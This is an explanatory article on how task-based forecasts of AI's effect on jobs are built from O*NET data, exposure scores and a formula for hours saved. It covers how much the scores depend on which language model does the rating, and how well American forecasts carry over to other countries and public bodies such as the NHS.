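# Do task-based forecasts of AI's impact hold across institutions and countries?

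## How a list of tasks becomes a forecast

A task-based forecast estimates how a technology will change work by examining the tasks that make up people's jobs. The forecaster starts from a standard list of the tasks in each occupation, judges which ones the technology could do or speed up, and adds up the results for an occupation, an employer or a whole economy. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, point out that the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all use task-based measures to describe which workers artificial intelligence (AI) may affect.

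Economists count tasks because a technology rarely takes over a whole job at once. A 2003 paper by David Autor and co-authors found that American work moved away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998, overwhelmingly within existing occupations and industries. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating time spent on work tasks* that counting only job titles would have missed most of that change.

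Many of these forecasts take their tasks from one American database, O\*NET. Researchers and governments then apply the results to other countries and to large public bodies such as Britain's National Health Service (NHS), whose staffing, rules and computers differ from those in the workplaces O\*NET describes. Whether a forecast still holds there depends on which of its inputs change.

### What O\*NET contains and who fills it in

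The Occupational Information Network (O\*NET) is the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, their tasks and the abilities they need. Trained analysts compiled its predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, by visiting workplaces to interview and watch workers. According to the National Academies, the 1991 edition described more than 12,000 titles. O\*NET has about 900 full occupational profiles and gets its task ratings from questionnaires.

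O\*NET's sampling plan for 2024 to 2027, submitted to the US Office of Management and Budget, sets out who answers its questionnaires. The survey contractor, RTI International, samples workplaces from a commercial list of roughly 18 million American establishments, then up to 20 employees from each workplace chosen. If workers are few or hard to reach, it recruits occupation experts instead. These experts have at least a year in the job, five years of doing, teaching or supervising it, and some experience of it within the past six months. Response rates have been falling, so the programme now relies more on experts. An occupation is ready for publication once it has at least 15 usable questionnaires on each of three subjects: work activities, working conditions and knowledge. Everyone also answers the same questions about tasks, so the task ratings for an occupation surveyed in workplaces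 are based on about 45 people or more.

O\*NET is detailed enough to tell a nurse's work from an accountant's, which is its purpose. Its planners state that they did not necessarily design the data to capture all the subtle differences between jobs in different industries. The sampling is especially coarse for public employers. It puts every government workplace into a single stratum, while private industry has at least four, because the employment statistics behind the sample group government workers under aggregate codes such as federal, state and local. An acute care nurse in a city-run hospital has the same profile as one in a private hospital. Even within the United States, then, O\*NET gives little help in comparing work in a public body with the same work elsewhere.

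Some of the data are also older than the rest. The August 2026 release, version 31.0, included new task ratings for 205 occupations, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* page, out of 911 with such ratings. A future release will expand the description of working conditions from 57 elements to 81, with additions including remote work, digital collaboration and electronic monitoring.

Tasks are the bottom layer of O\*NET's hierarchy. Release 31.0 has 18,838 tasks, each belonging to exactly one occupation. The total varies slightly by release, and several studies from 2026 use 18,796. Above the tasks are about 2,000 detailed work activities, which different occupations can share. O\*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* file lists 2,087, while *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,040. The detailed activities group into 332 intermediate activities, then 37 work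 activities, then 9 broad ones.

The layer a forecaster chooses affects the forecast. The detailed activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both casino cashiers who cash cheques at a window and online merchants who email customers to confirm orders, but only the merchants do that work entirely on a computer. Dorsey and Oppler, two specialists at the Human Resources Research Organization, say that the finer the description of a job, the harder it is to generalise from it. A broad activity probably exists in every country, but a forecaster learns little from scoring it. A precise task supports a sharper judgement but includes more assumptions about how Americans organise the job.

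### Giving a task an exposure score

An exposure score rates how far AI could do a task or speed it up. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. It rates tasks by whether access to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would let a person finish them in half the time or less at the same quality. Quality counts as the same if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped.

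Each task falls into one of three classes, depending on the answer. Eloundou and colleagues then turn the classes into numbers in three ways, called α, β and ζ.

| Class | Test | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The LLM saves little or no time, or lowers quality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E1, direct exposure | The LLM alone at least halves the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2, exposure with added software | The LLM alone does not halve the time, but software built on it could | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

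A fourth label, E3, marks tasks that need the model to handle images, and the analysis merges it with E2. Eloundou and colleagues labelled the activities by hand with a group of hired annotators, and GPT-4 labelled the tasks separately. The two sets of labels do not always match. The annotators knew the models well but mostly did not know the occupations, which Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

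On the human labels, the average occupation scored 0.14 on α, 0.30 on β and 0.46 on ζ. About a seventh of an average job's tasks were therefore open to an LLM on its own in 2023, and nearly half would be open to one with the right software around it. The difference consists of tasks that needed tools someone had yet to build or install. The β score gives these tasks half credit because they need extra investment, and most later work has used β. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle whether half is the right credit, because the choice depends on how much unrealised potential a forecaster wants to count today.

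The scores also depend on when they were made. Mouchel and colleagues assume in their 2026 rubric an AI agent that can browse the public web and work in ordinary office software through the worker's own account. A task that needed added software in 2023 may no longer need it, but researchers still used the 2023 scores in employment studies published in 2026.

Exposure measures what is technically possible. A high score does not show that anyone uses AI for the task, that an employer would gain by it, or that the worker's job is in danger. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when adoption would come, and they did not separate tools that help workers from tools that replace them. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the main methods, notes that most leave out costs, incentives and the reorganisation of work.

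### Adding tasks up to an occupation

A forecaster scores an occupation by taking a weighted average of its tasks' scores. Eloundou and colleagues base the weights on O\*NET's distinction between core and supplemental tasks. A task is "core" if at least 67% of respondents call it relevant to their job and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5. Otherwise it is "supplemental". Core tasks get twice the weight of supplemental ones.

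A hypothetical hospital ward assistant has four tasks. Drafting discharge letters is core and directly exposed (E1). Booking follow-up appointments is core and exposed with added software (E2). Taking patients to the scanner is core and not exposed (E0). Writing the staff newsletter is supplemental and directly exposed (E1). Each core task has a weight of 1 and the supplemental task has a weight of 0.5, so the weights sum to 3.5. The β score is therefore (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5) / 3.5, or 57%.

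Now suppose the assistant spends 65% of the day taking patients to the scanner, 15% on letters, 15% on bookings and 5% on the newsletter. Weighted by time, β is 0 + 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.05, or 27.5%. The job looks half as exposed, although the task labels are the same. The time-weighted figure is the relevant one for estimating how many hours AI could save.

O\*NET does not record how long workers spend on each task. Its *Task Ratings* file covers importance, relevance and frequency, with frequency in seven bands from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". A task that workers do every hour may take one minute or fifty. To fill this gap, some researchers weight tasks by importance, some weight them by frequency, and some ask a language model how long workers spend on each task.

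Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a more explicit procedure. They convert the frequency bands into the number of times a day a worker does each task. They then ask a language model which of two tasks takes longer to do once, repeat this for many pairs, and solve for durations that match those rankings and together fill one working day. Under the 2023 weighting, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks were exposed, mostly planning treatments, keeping records and making referrals. The new estimate is that those tasks take 16% of the therapist's working time. The new weights also changed 11 of the 25 occupations at the top of the exposure ranking. These time shares are still estimates that rest partly on a model's judgments of how long tasks take, although the researchers checked them against answers from workers in several occupations.

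### The formula

An exposure score covers only part of the distance to a forecast. The full calculation for a place c, which may be a country, a hospital or a government department, is:

Hours saved in c = the sum, over all occupations and tasks, of N × s × x × a × g

Output gained in c = hours saved in c × k

| Factor | Meaning | Where forecasters usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Workers in the occupation in place c, counted in the hours they work | Employment statistics |
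| s | Share of working time that the task takes | O\*NET ratings, or estimates built on them |
| x | Whether AI can do the task or speed it up (the exposure score) | A rubric such as that of Eloundou and colleagues |
| a | Share of cases in which workers use AI for the task | Surveys, usage records or an assumption |
| g | Share of the task's time that AI saves when workers use it | Trials, or the rubric's threshold of one half |
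| k | Share of the saved time that turns into more output, better service or lower cost | Usually an assumption |

The factor a stands for adoption, meaning actual use of AI by workers or organisations. Bick and colleagues measured something close to it in the United States. In four survey waves between August 2025 and May 2026, they asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important activities they did, and for which of these they regularly used generative AI. Two in five detailed activities had adoption above 20%, and none was above 70%. The factor a is probably lower than the survey's adoption rate because it is a share of cases rather than of workers, and a worker who uses AI for one report in five can still be a regular user.

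Adoption also spreads over time across workers, organisations and countries, a process called diffusion. Any forecast with a date needs an assumption about the speed of diffusion, because task scores don't measure it. Leaving diffusion out amounts to setting *a* to 1, which assumes that everyone uses AI for everything it can help with.

For g, forecasters often borrow the rubric's own threshold and assume that AI halves the time of every exposed task, but experiments suggest smaller savings. In their review *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues found productivity gains of about 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments. If those gains are measured as output per hour, they correspond to time savings of roughly 17 to 38% and 13 to 23%. Halving the time would be a gain of 100%. Over 70% of the experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks, so they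 probably overstate the savings in ordinary work. However, they used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may save more. Eloundou and colleagues themselves guessed that real savings would be smaller than their labels implied.

The conversion rate, k, describes what happens to the time AI saves. Ten minutes saved between two appointments may let a clinic see another patient, give a clinician more time to write a note, or have no noticeable effect. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that traditional companies often change little about how they organise work even when individual employees become more productive, which is one reason to expect k to be below 1.

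In an invented example, a public agency has 1,000 staff who each work 1,600 hours a year, or 1.6 million hours in total. AI can halve the time they spend on tasks that take up 40% of those hours. If staff used it every time they did those tasks, they would save 20% of their hours (0.4 × 0.5), or 320,000 hours a year. If they used it in 30% of cases, they would save 6%, or 96,000 hours. If the agency could put half of that saved time to use, the gain would be 3%, or 48,000 hours, with the same staff, tasks and technology as in the 20% case.

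Multiplying averages in this way can mislead. Suppose the exposed 40% consists of two tasks that each take 20% of the time, and AI cuts the first by 80% and the second by 20%, so the average cut is still one half. If staff use AI for 60% of the first task and never for the second, average use is still 30%, but the saving is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 9.6%. If they instead use it for 60% of the second task and never for the first, the saving is 2.4%. The calculation from averages gave 6% for both. The formula therefore multiplies the figures for each task before adding the results, and a single national figure for "AI use at work" cannot replace a.

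The sum also assumes separability, meaning that speeding up one task brings its full benefit whatever happens to the others. Eloundou and colleagues warned that some tasks have to wait for earlier ones, and that their analysis would be largely invalid if a breakdown into tasks misdescribes how people do most of their work.

### Carrying a forecast to another place

External validity is whether a result found in one population or setting holds in another. Under the formula, a task-based forecast built in place A holds in place B if the factors the forecaster carried over have about the same values in B, at least for the tasks that take up most of the hours. Any factor that differs needs to be measured again in B.

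Many cross-country forecasts replace only N. The forecaster takes American task scores, matches American occupations to foreign ones with a crosswalk (a table that pairs the codes of two classifications), and multiplies by the other country's employment figures, leaving the American s and x unchanged. The practice predates ChatGPT. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne rated American occupations for their risk of automation in 2013, and according to Epoch AI, several authors then repeated the exercise for other countries' labour markets without significant changes in method. Forecasts for the British public sector, including one from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, also start from O\*NET tasks.

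Changing N alone can still produce large differences between countries. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed to AI, against 0.4% in low-income ones. A gap like that can arise because rich countries employ a larger share of their workers in offices. It isn't evidence that clerks in Nairobi and Chicago spend their days doing the same work.

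N is the easiest factor to replace with local data, since most governments publish employment by occupation. However, the American figures mainly cover documented employees in the formal economy, and many countries have large informal workforces that are harder to count. The factor x is the most likely to carry over between countries. If the task and the AI system are the same, its value should be much the same in Britain as in the United States. It can still change with the language of the work, and for E2 tasks it depends on whether the added software exists for local systems.

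The time share s is a weaker candidate, because employers divide work differently. Letters take up little of a doctor's day in a hospital that employs secretaries to type them, but may take up a good deal of it in one that doesn't. One alternative is to build the scores from what workers in each country report about their own jobs. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) does this for 108 countries with about 89% of the world's employment, although the estimates for countries without a survey come from a statistical model.

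Adoption and conversion need local measurement almost by definition, because they depend on what an employer has bought, what its rules permit and what its managers do with the time saved, none of which appears in a list of tasks. The time saving g transfers partly. A trial in one hospital gives some evidence about the next, but the saving depends on how long the task took before, so an organisation that already uses good templates for its letters has less to gain.

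Small differences in several factors can produce a large error because the factors multiply. Suppose workers in a new place spend three quarters as much time on the exposed tasks as workers where the forecast came from, use AI half as often, and turn into output a share of the saved time that is two thirds as large. The true gain is then 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.67, or about a quarter of the forecast, even though each difference might look tolerable on its own.

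A forecast's ranking of occupations can be more reliable than its total. If adoption in a country is half the American rate in every occupation, the hours saved fall by half but the ranking stays the same. A government could still use the ranking to decide where to start training staff, but a finance ministry that had already subtracted the forecast savings from a hospital's budget would have cut too much. Even the ranking fails if adoption is low in some occupations and high in others.

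## What an exposure score measures, and how much it depends on the rater

The exposure score x is the factor most likely to carry over across countries, but that helps only if the American score is reliable and valid. A score is unreliable if another rater following the same rules gets a different number. It lacks construct validity if it does not measure what it is meant to measure. Raters can agree closely and still all measure the wrong thing, so reliability and validity need separate tests.

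### Four AI models, one rubric

Most studies of AI and jobs use the task labels that GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues in 2023. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same rubric and O\*NET tasks. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, report that these models agreed on only 57 to 73% of task labels, and that mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51.

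Accounts of the study differ on what the range of 14 to 51% measures. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes it as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) describes it as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". Northwestern's description fits the abstract of the original paper, which reports a 3.6-fold gap in mean exposure. Northwestern separately reports that the share of occupations at high risk ranges from 3% under one model to 51% under another.

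A gap this large outweighs most other uncertainties in a forecast. In the earlier example of an agency whose staff work 1.6 million hours a year, suppose that AI halves the time each exposed task takes and that staff always use it. They save 112,000 hours a year if 14% of their time is exposed, and 408,000 if 51% is.

AI models' exposure ratings differ much more for some jobs than for others. According to the Financial Times column *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%. Claude also gave high scores to chief executives and factory supervisors, whom Gemini rated very low. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models differ most on supervisory jobs and on jobs that mix cognitive and physical work, while ratings of purely physical or purely linguistic work are stable. Hospitals employ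 many people in the jobs where the models differ most, including ward managers and nurses.

Some of the disagreement may reflect real progress in AI. Newer models were trained on more text about what AI can do, and GPT-5 rated jobs about twice as exposed as GPT-4 had. But Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 were the furthest apart, and both date from 2025, so progress in AI can't explain that gap. It probably comes from different interpretations of the question. Yin and co-authors also call the method circular, because it uses AI to measure exposure to AI. A researcher who reruns the 2023 rubric with a 2026 model cannot tell how much of the change in scores comes from better AI and how much from a different rater.

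### How the rater changed the sign of an employment estimate

Economists use exposure scores to look for early effects of AI on employment. A common design, difference-in-differences, compares the change in employment after a certain date in highly exposed places or occupations with the change in less exposed ones. If employment in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between the two changes estimates the effect of AI.

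Yin and colleagues ran this design with each rater's scores. Among individual workers, the size of the estimate varied 2.4-fold. Among counties, the estimates ranged from a statistically significant fall in employment to a rise that was not statistically significant. According to the Financial Times column, the negative result came from GPT-4's scores and the positive one from Gemini's.

Doubling every score would halve the estimate without changing its sign, so for the result to reverse, the raters must also have disagreed about which occupations are more exposed than others. A county counts as exposed when many of its workers hold high-scoring jobs, so ranking managers and supervisors higher changes which counties count as exposed. Yin's article for IZA World of Labor describes the reversed result as a prediction of employment gains, but the estimate is statistically insignificant and is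 better read as a failure to find the loss that appeared with GPT-4's scores.

The sign of the estimate varies less between raters in a larger national dataset. In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, Ogut and Yin (2026) matched six exposure scores to 8.88 million survey records of American workers from 2015 to 2024. The ratings by GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all gave negative estimates for employment after 2022, between -0.262 and -0.197. A method that combined them with one older score gave -0.239. When they left out the pandemic years, the estimate was 0.042 (standard error 0.114), which is indistinguishable from zero. In this dataset, the choice of years mattered more than the choice among the four raters.

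Exposure scores based on records of actual AI use, rather than on raters' judgments, also depend on their source. In *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), switching only the AI platform that supplied the records changed the employment estimate by a factor of 1.9.

### Exposure to AI, or cognitive work?

Even if every rater agreed, the scores might measure something other than AI. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, tested this for two of the most cited scores across 773 occupations. One was the GPT-4 score from Eloundou and colleagues. The other was the AI Occupational Exposure index (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021), which uses ratings of how closely AI applications relate to the abilities each occupation needs.

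Although the two scores were built with different methods, their correlation is 0.86. This agreement may not confirm either score, because both also follow a simple index of how much cognitive ability a job needs, with correlations of 0.85 for the Felten index and 0.70 for the GPT-4 score. With an index of manual ability, the correlations are -0.91 and -0.83. Rai also finds that jobs with higher scores pay more overall, but among jobs with similar cognitive content, those with higher scores on either measure pay less. Rai concludes that both scores are largely a new label for cognitive work.

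Language models work with language, however, so a valid score should be higher for jobs that consist of reading and writing. A correlation of 0.70 also leaves about half of the variation in the GPT-4 score unexplained. Rai's test therefore shows that the scores make it hard to separate the effect of AI from anything else that happened to office workers, but not that they are wrong about which jobs AI can help with.

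Ogut and Yin's results illustrate that problem. Employment in high-scoring occupations rose in 2020 and 2021, as professional work moved online during the pandemic. The rise had nothing to do with AI, but including those years in a comparison makes the period after 2022 look like a decline. Ogut and Yin also built a formula from 83 ordinary O\*NET ratings, such as reading comprehension and static strength, and it ranked occupations almost exactly as their combined AI score did (a rank correlation of 0.96). They fitted the formula to that score, so a good match is not surprising, but at the level of whole occupations the AI score still seems to add little to what O\*NET already records about the kind of work.

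Michael Webb's 2020 score behaves differently because Webb built it without asking anyone to judge the tasks. It measures how much the wording of an occupation's tasks overlaps with the wording of AI patents. These patents can cover more than office work, so one for software that inspects welds could raise a welder's score. They also predate ChatGPT. Rai found almost no correlation between this score and the other two (0.03 and -0.03), and a correlation of only 0.13 with cognitive ability. In Ogut and Yin's data, it gave a slightly positive employment estimate of 0.023, also indistinguishable from zero.

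That independence does not make the patent score better, and Rai notes that nobody in this comparison tested whether it is valid in its own right. Ogut and Yin treat it as measuring something different, closer to whether inventors are working on technology that could replace a task than to whether a chatbot can help with it today. Choosing one of these scores therefore means choosing a definition of exposure, and forecasters should state which one they are using.

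### Weights, credit and cut-offs

Turning task labels into a published exposure score requires more choices, including how to weight the tasks. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, object that O\*NET's core and supplemental classes treat every core task as equally time-consuming, and that asking a language model for the weights adds another judgment that nobody can inspect. They instead use shares derived from workers' answers about their tasks. This is an improvement, but the shares only approximate working time because O\*NET does not record how long tasks take.

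The credit given to tasks that AI could speed up only with added software has a bigger effect. Later in 2026, Mouchel and colleagues published an index that anyone can recalculate under different assumptions. Seven openly available models rate every O\*NET task. One version of the index averages the models equally, and another weights them to match records of Claude use. The table shows how many American workers, in millions, are in occupations scoring above 0.5.

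| Credit for tasks that need added software or vision | 2023 scores | New index, equal weights | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| One quarter | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| One half (the usual choice) | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Three quarters | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the same task labels, the 2023 scores count anywhere from about 4% to about 57% of workers as exposed, depending on this credit. The new index is less sensitive to it because its models put only 12 to 24% of tasks in the classes that depend on the credit, compared with 41% in 2023. The new index finds more exposed workers than the 2023 scores in some rows of the table and fewer in others.

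The number of workers counted as exposed also depends on the cut-off. A forecaster who counts occupations above 0.5 treats a job at 0.49 as unexposed and a job at 0.51 as fully exposed. When Mouchel and colleagues gave their models extra evidence about each task, 136 occupations with 19.8 million workers dropped below the cut-off in the version fitted to Claude use. Average exposure across all workers would have changed much less abruptly.

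Fitting the index to Claude use introduces its own bias toward low ratings, because more than 90% of tasks show no recorded use. The model that gives the lowest ratings therefore tends to get the most weight, and Qwen3, which rates tasks low, received about half of it. The fitted version also halves measured exposure for the lowest-paid fifth of workers but cuts it by only a sixth for the highest-paid fifth. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the equally weighted version for measuring what AI can do.

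### Rating tasks from documented evidence

Mouchel and colleagues proposed giving the model extra evidence in their May paper. They argue that a model should not rate a task from memory alone, and that others should be able to reproduce each rating and see the reasons for it. In the later index, a search program finds up to five relevant passages for each task from about 53,500 news reports and research abstracts. The model also receives facts about the job from O\*NET, such as how much of it is face to face. It must then divide the task into two to five steps and label the whole task by the step that takes the most time, so a minor step that AI can speed up no longer decides the result.

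Some scores changed a great deal. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 in the 2023 version to 0.21, and the score for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05, since much of their work happens in real time with other people. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The new scores come from the version fitted to Claude use, so the new evidence accounts for only part of each change.

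Evidence also made the ratings more stable. In the May paper, Mouchel and colleagues found that raising the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, from 0 to 1 changed over 20% of labels when it rated from memory, but under 1.6% when it had the evidence. Where the two methods disagreed, human and AI judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72% of cases.

Later results from Mouchel and colleagues weaken the case for accuracy. In tests of the new index, models without the evidence separated physical from non-physical tasks better than models with it. Adding the evidence mainly lowered the scores, from a mean of 0.465 to 0.311. The researchers also set aside the side-by-side comparisons they had run while developing the index, because they had hand-picked the tasks. Stable ratings are useful but can still be wrong. The sources are all in English and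 mostly cover business and technology, so a low score for manual work may only mean that few journalists have written about it.

### Why rankings hold up better than levels

Even so, there is good evidence that exposure scores rank occupations reliably. Ogut and Yin found correlations above 0.88 between every pair of their four AI raters. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had three newer models rate how easily developers could train AI to do each task through trial and reward. Each model's occupation scores correlated at 0.965 or more with those of their main model, although one model's average was 33 out of 100 and the other two averaged about 29. Fourteen models that rated Chinese job advertisements for *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) also agreed closely, and their combined rating was steadier than any single one.

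Other results show less agreement. Northwestern's account of the study by Yin and colleagues quotes Yin as saying that the models' rankings "barely correlate", which seems inconsistent with the published correlations above 0.88 for the same four models. The published correlations deserve more weight because the quoted remark includes no number. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), two Claude models agreed well on 114 tasks (0.77), but their correlations with an OpenAI model were only 0.41 and 0.31. The ranking also depends on how much credit tasks get for exposure that requires added software. At half credit, the new index fitted to Claude use and the 2023 scores rank occupations very similarly (0.92), but the correlation drops to 0.54 if only direct exposure counts.

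Raters can also reach a high correlation across all occupations by agreeing on the obvious cases, even if they differ on the jobs in between. Almost any rater will put proofreaders above dishwashers, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored 44% of tasks at zero because those tasks need a physical body. A hospital planner can tell without a model that medical secretaries are more exposed than porters. It is harder to tell how secretaries compare with pharmacists, ward managers and junior doctors, and raters are least consistent on some of those jobs.

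A forecaster can therefore claim that one broad group of jobs is more exposed than another, provided the order stays the same when the rater or the credit for added software changes. For closer comparisons, the forecaster should show where the raters disagree. Any total, such as hours saved or workers affected, should be given as a range from several models, with the date, rubric and weights stated. In *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth tells policymakers that exposure scores "are not measurements; they are conjecture". That is too harsh on the broad rankings but about right for a single national total. A government that uses American scores should also use this range, because its own figure for x will be at least as uncertain as the American one.

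## Whether the same job title means the same work in another country

Even a reliable American score may not fit another country. People with the same job title may divide their time differently (the factor s) or work in conditions where AI can do less (the factor x). Economists have found evidence of the first problem. In 2013 Frey and Osborne put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation by giving each occupation one probability and counting everyone in the high-risk occupations. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the OECD, used what individual workers reported doing and got 9%, both in the United States and on average across 21 OECD countries.

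"The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries" used workers' reports from PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills. It estimated from the American responses how Frey and Osborne's risk scores varied with the tasks people did, then applied that relationship to respondents in other countries. Many people in "high-risk" occupations spent part of their time on work that machines of the period could not do, such as dealing with customers, so fewer jobs counted as high risk. Some of the drop probably came from the method. "High risk" meant a probability above 70%, and predictions from a regression usually sit closer to the average than the original scores, so fewer jobs cross a high cut-off. Both sets of estimates describe the technology of the early 2010s and are out of date, but researchers still link American scores to survey answers and apply the link abroad.

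### How a crosswalk carries American scores abroad

Many governments publish employment by the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08), which has 436 occupations in 43 broader groups. O\*NET uses American codes instead. A forecaster who wants to combine the two usually works in four steps:

1. Score the O\*NET tasks and average them for each American occupation.
2. Look up each American occupation in a crosswalk, such as the one from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, to find the ISCO occupations that match it.
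3. Average the scores of all the American occupations that match the same ISCO group.
4. Multiply each group's score by the number of people the other country employs in it, add up the results and divide by total employment.

The third step involves a choice of weights. Suppose two American occupations match one ISCO group, and one scores 0.8 and the other 0.4. Their simple average is 0.6. If the United States employs three times as many people in the lower-scoring occupation, the average weighted by American employment is 0.5. But if the other country employs almost nobody in the lower-scoring occupation, the right figure for that country is close to 0.8. Foreign employment data often can't show which figure is right, because they count only the whole group.

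The fourth step assumes much more, for example that an accountant in Senegal does the same tasks as an American accountant, spends the same share of the day on each, and uses software that works equally well.

Mismatched classifications can also reduce the number of occupations a study covers. Lund and colleagues describe research on chatbot use in Denmark that had to leave out every occupation without a clean match between the American and international codes. They also point out that O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, the people who label and clean the data behind AI systems, although companies often send this work to poorer countries.

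O\*NET, the American task list, has few farming tasks. Only 193 of its nearly 19,000 tasks have skilled farm, forestry and fishery workers as their main ISCO group, according to *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how much work people could delegate to AI agents. That group employs a large share of workers in low-income countries. *The Delegation Divide* also tests the effect of replacing O\*NET tasks with ESCO, a European list of skills and occupations. The slope of its regression across countries fell from 7.23 to 6.92 when only the farming tasks were replaced, and to 4.66 when all of them were. Replacing the whole list therefore removed about a third of the estimated effect, even though the countries and their workers were the same. ESCO is also a single list applied to every country, so 4.66 is not necessarily closer to the truth.

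Applying the same occupation scores in every country can produce odd results even without a crosswalk. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) scored 141 countries using occupation scores that International Labour Organization (ILO) researchers had built directly for ISCO from nearly 30,000 Polish tasks. Luxembourg scored highest (0.37) and Burundi lowest (0.14). About 69% of Burundi's score came from subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers, so the estimate for one of the world's poorest countries depends mostly on a score for subsistence work built from Polish data.

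Murugan and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore differences in tasks within an occupation, though they suggest that combining different occupations into broad groups may matter more. The share of white-collar workers alone explains 91% of the variation in their index. So when scores are the same in every country, a national exposure figure is close to a measure of that share, which is useful but already available from employment statistics without rating any tasks.

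Research on remote work had the same problem. In 2020 Dingel and Neiman used O\*NET to estimate which jobs people could do from home. Gottlieb and co-authors showed that the method overstates the share in poorer countries, where people in the same occupations use fewer digital tools.

### Using workers' own answers in place of O\*NET

The most direct remedy is to find out what people do in each country. *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025), the source of the 108-country estimates above, extends the approach of Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn to AI. It starts from the Felten index, which links ten AI applications, such as translation, to O\*NET's 52 abilities.

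O\*NET has no ability ratings for Polish or Kenyan workers, but interviewers in many countries have asked workers how often they write, calculate, give presentations, fill in forms or use email. Lewandowski and colleagues chose 18 such questions from PIAAC. For each of 35 O\*NET abilities, they used American respondents to estimate how the answers to between three and eight of these questions predict the rating of a worker's occupation. They then applied the same equations to workers elsewhere, so two accountants in different countries, or in the same office, can get different scores.

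The substitution works well in the United States, where the survey-based scores correlate across broad occupational groups at 0.91 with the Felten index and 0.92 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Those two indexes are hard to distinguish from a measure of cognitive work, so the survey-based scores probably share that weakness.

Surveys with suitable questions exist for 53 countries. Most took part in PIAAC, which mainly covers richer countries. A World Bank survey of 12 low- and middle-income countries and a Chinese survey of urban workers cover the rest. For another 55 countries, about half the total of 108, Lewandowski and colleagues predicted the scores from national data such as income per person, schooling and internet use. They made no predictions for countries poorer than Kenya, the group that American scores are likely to fit worst.

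With the original American scores, workers in the least developed countries are on average about 0.5 American standard deviations less exposed than American workers. With scores from local answers, the gap is 0.8. The extra 0.3 comes from people with the same job titles doing different work.

Lewandowski and colleagues then split each country's gap with the United States into three parts: the gap that would exist if the country had the American mix of occupations but its own scores, the gap that would exist if it had its own mix but American scores, and an interaction term for the remainder. Across the surveyed countries, differences in tasks account for 78% of the variance in exposure, differences in occupational mix for 31%, and the interaction for -9%. Their introduction combines the last two and attributes 22% to occupational mix.

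The interaction is negative because poorer countries have fewer managers and professionals, and those they have get lower scores. Applying the American occupational mix to a poor country counts those low scores for many more of these workers than the country has, and the interaction offsets the excess.

A forecast that replaces only N captures the occupational mix but misses the larger part of the difference between countries. The size of the error depends on the job. Scores differ most between countries for managers, professionals and technicians. Clerical workers have the highest scores at every level of income, and their scores vary much less. An American estimate is therefore safer to use abroad for a records clerk than for a hospital manager, a job on which AI raters also disagree.

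The work done under a job title also changes over time. PIAAC has surveyed 13 high-income countries twice in enough detail to compare the early or mid-2010s with 2022 and 2023. Exposure rose in all of them except Hungary, mainly because tasks changed within occupations.

The method still depends on American data in that it assumes an answer reflects the same abilities everywhere, so that someone who emails daily in Accra uses roughly the same abilities as an American who does. It also uses the email question as a proxy for nearly all of the 35 abilities, including physical ones such as stamina. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that computer use is the largest driver of differences between countries, accounting for 24 to 45% of the variance depending on the specification, but part of that result follows from how they built the score.

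The data are weakest for poor countries. The World Bank survey, conducted between 2012 and 2014, covers only towns and cities, so Lewandowski and colleagues left skilled farmers out of the comparison in every country. Its answers are also less detailed. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only the questions and answers that the survey shares with PIAAC, the new ranking of countries correlated at 0.69 with the original. The 78% is good evidence that tasks matter more than job titles, but its exact size depends on old surveys and a crude measure of tasks.

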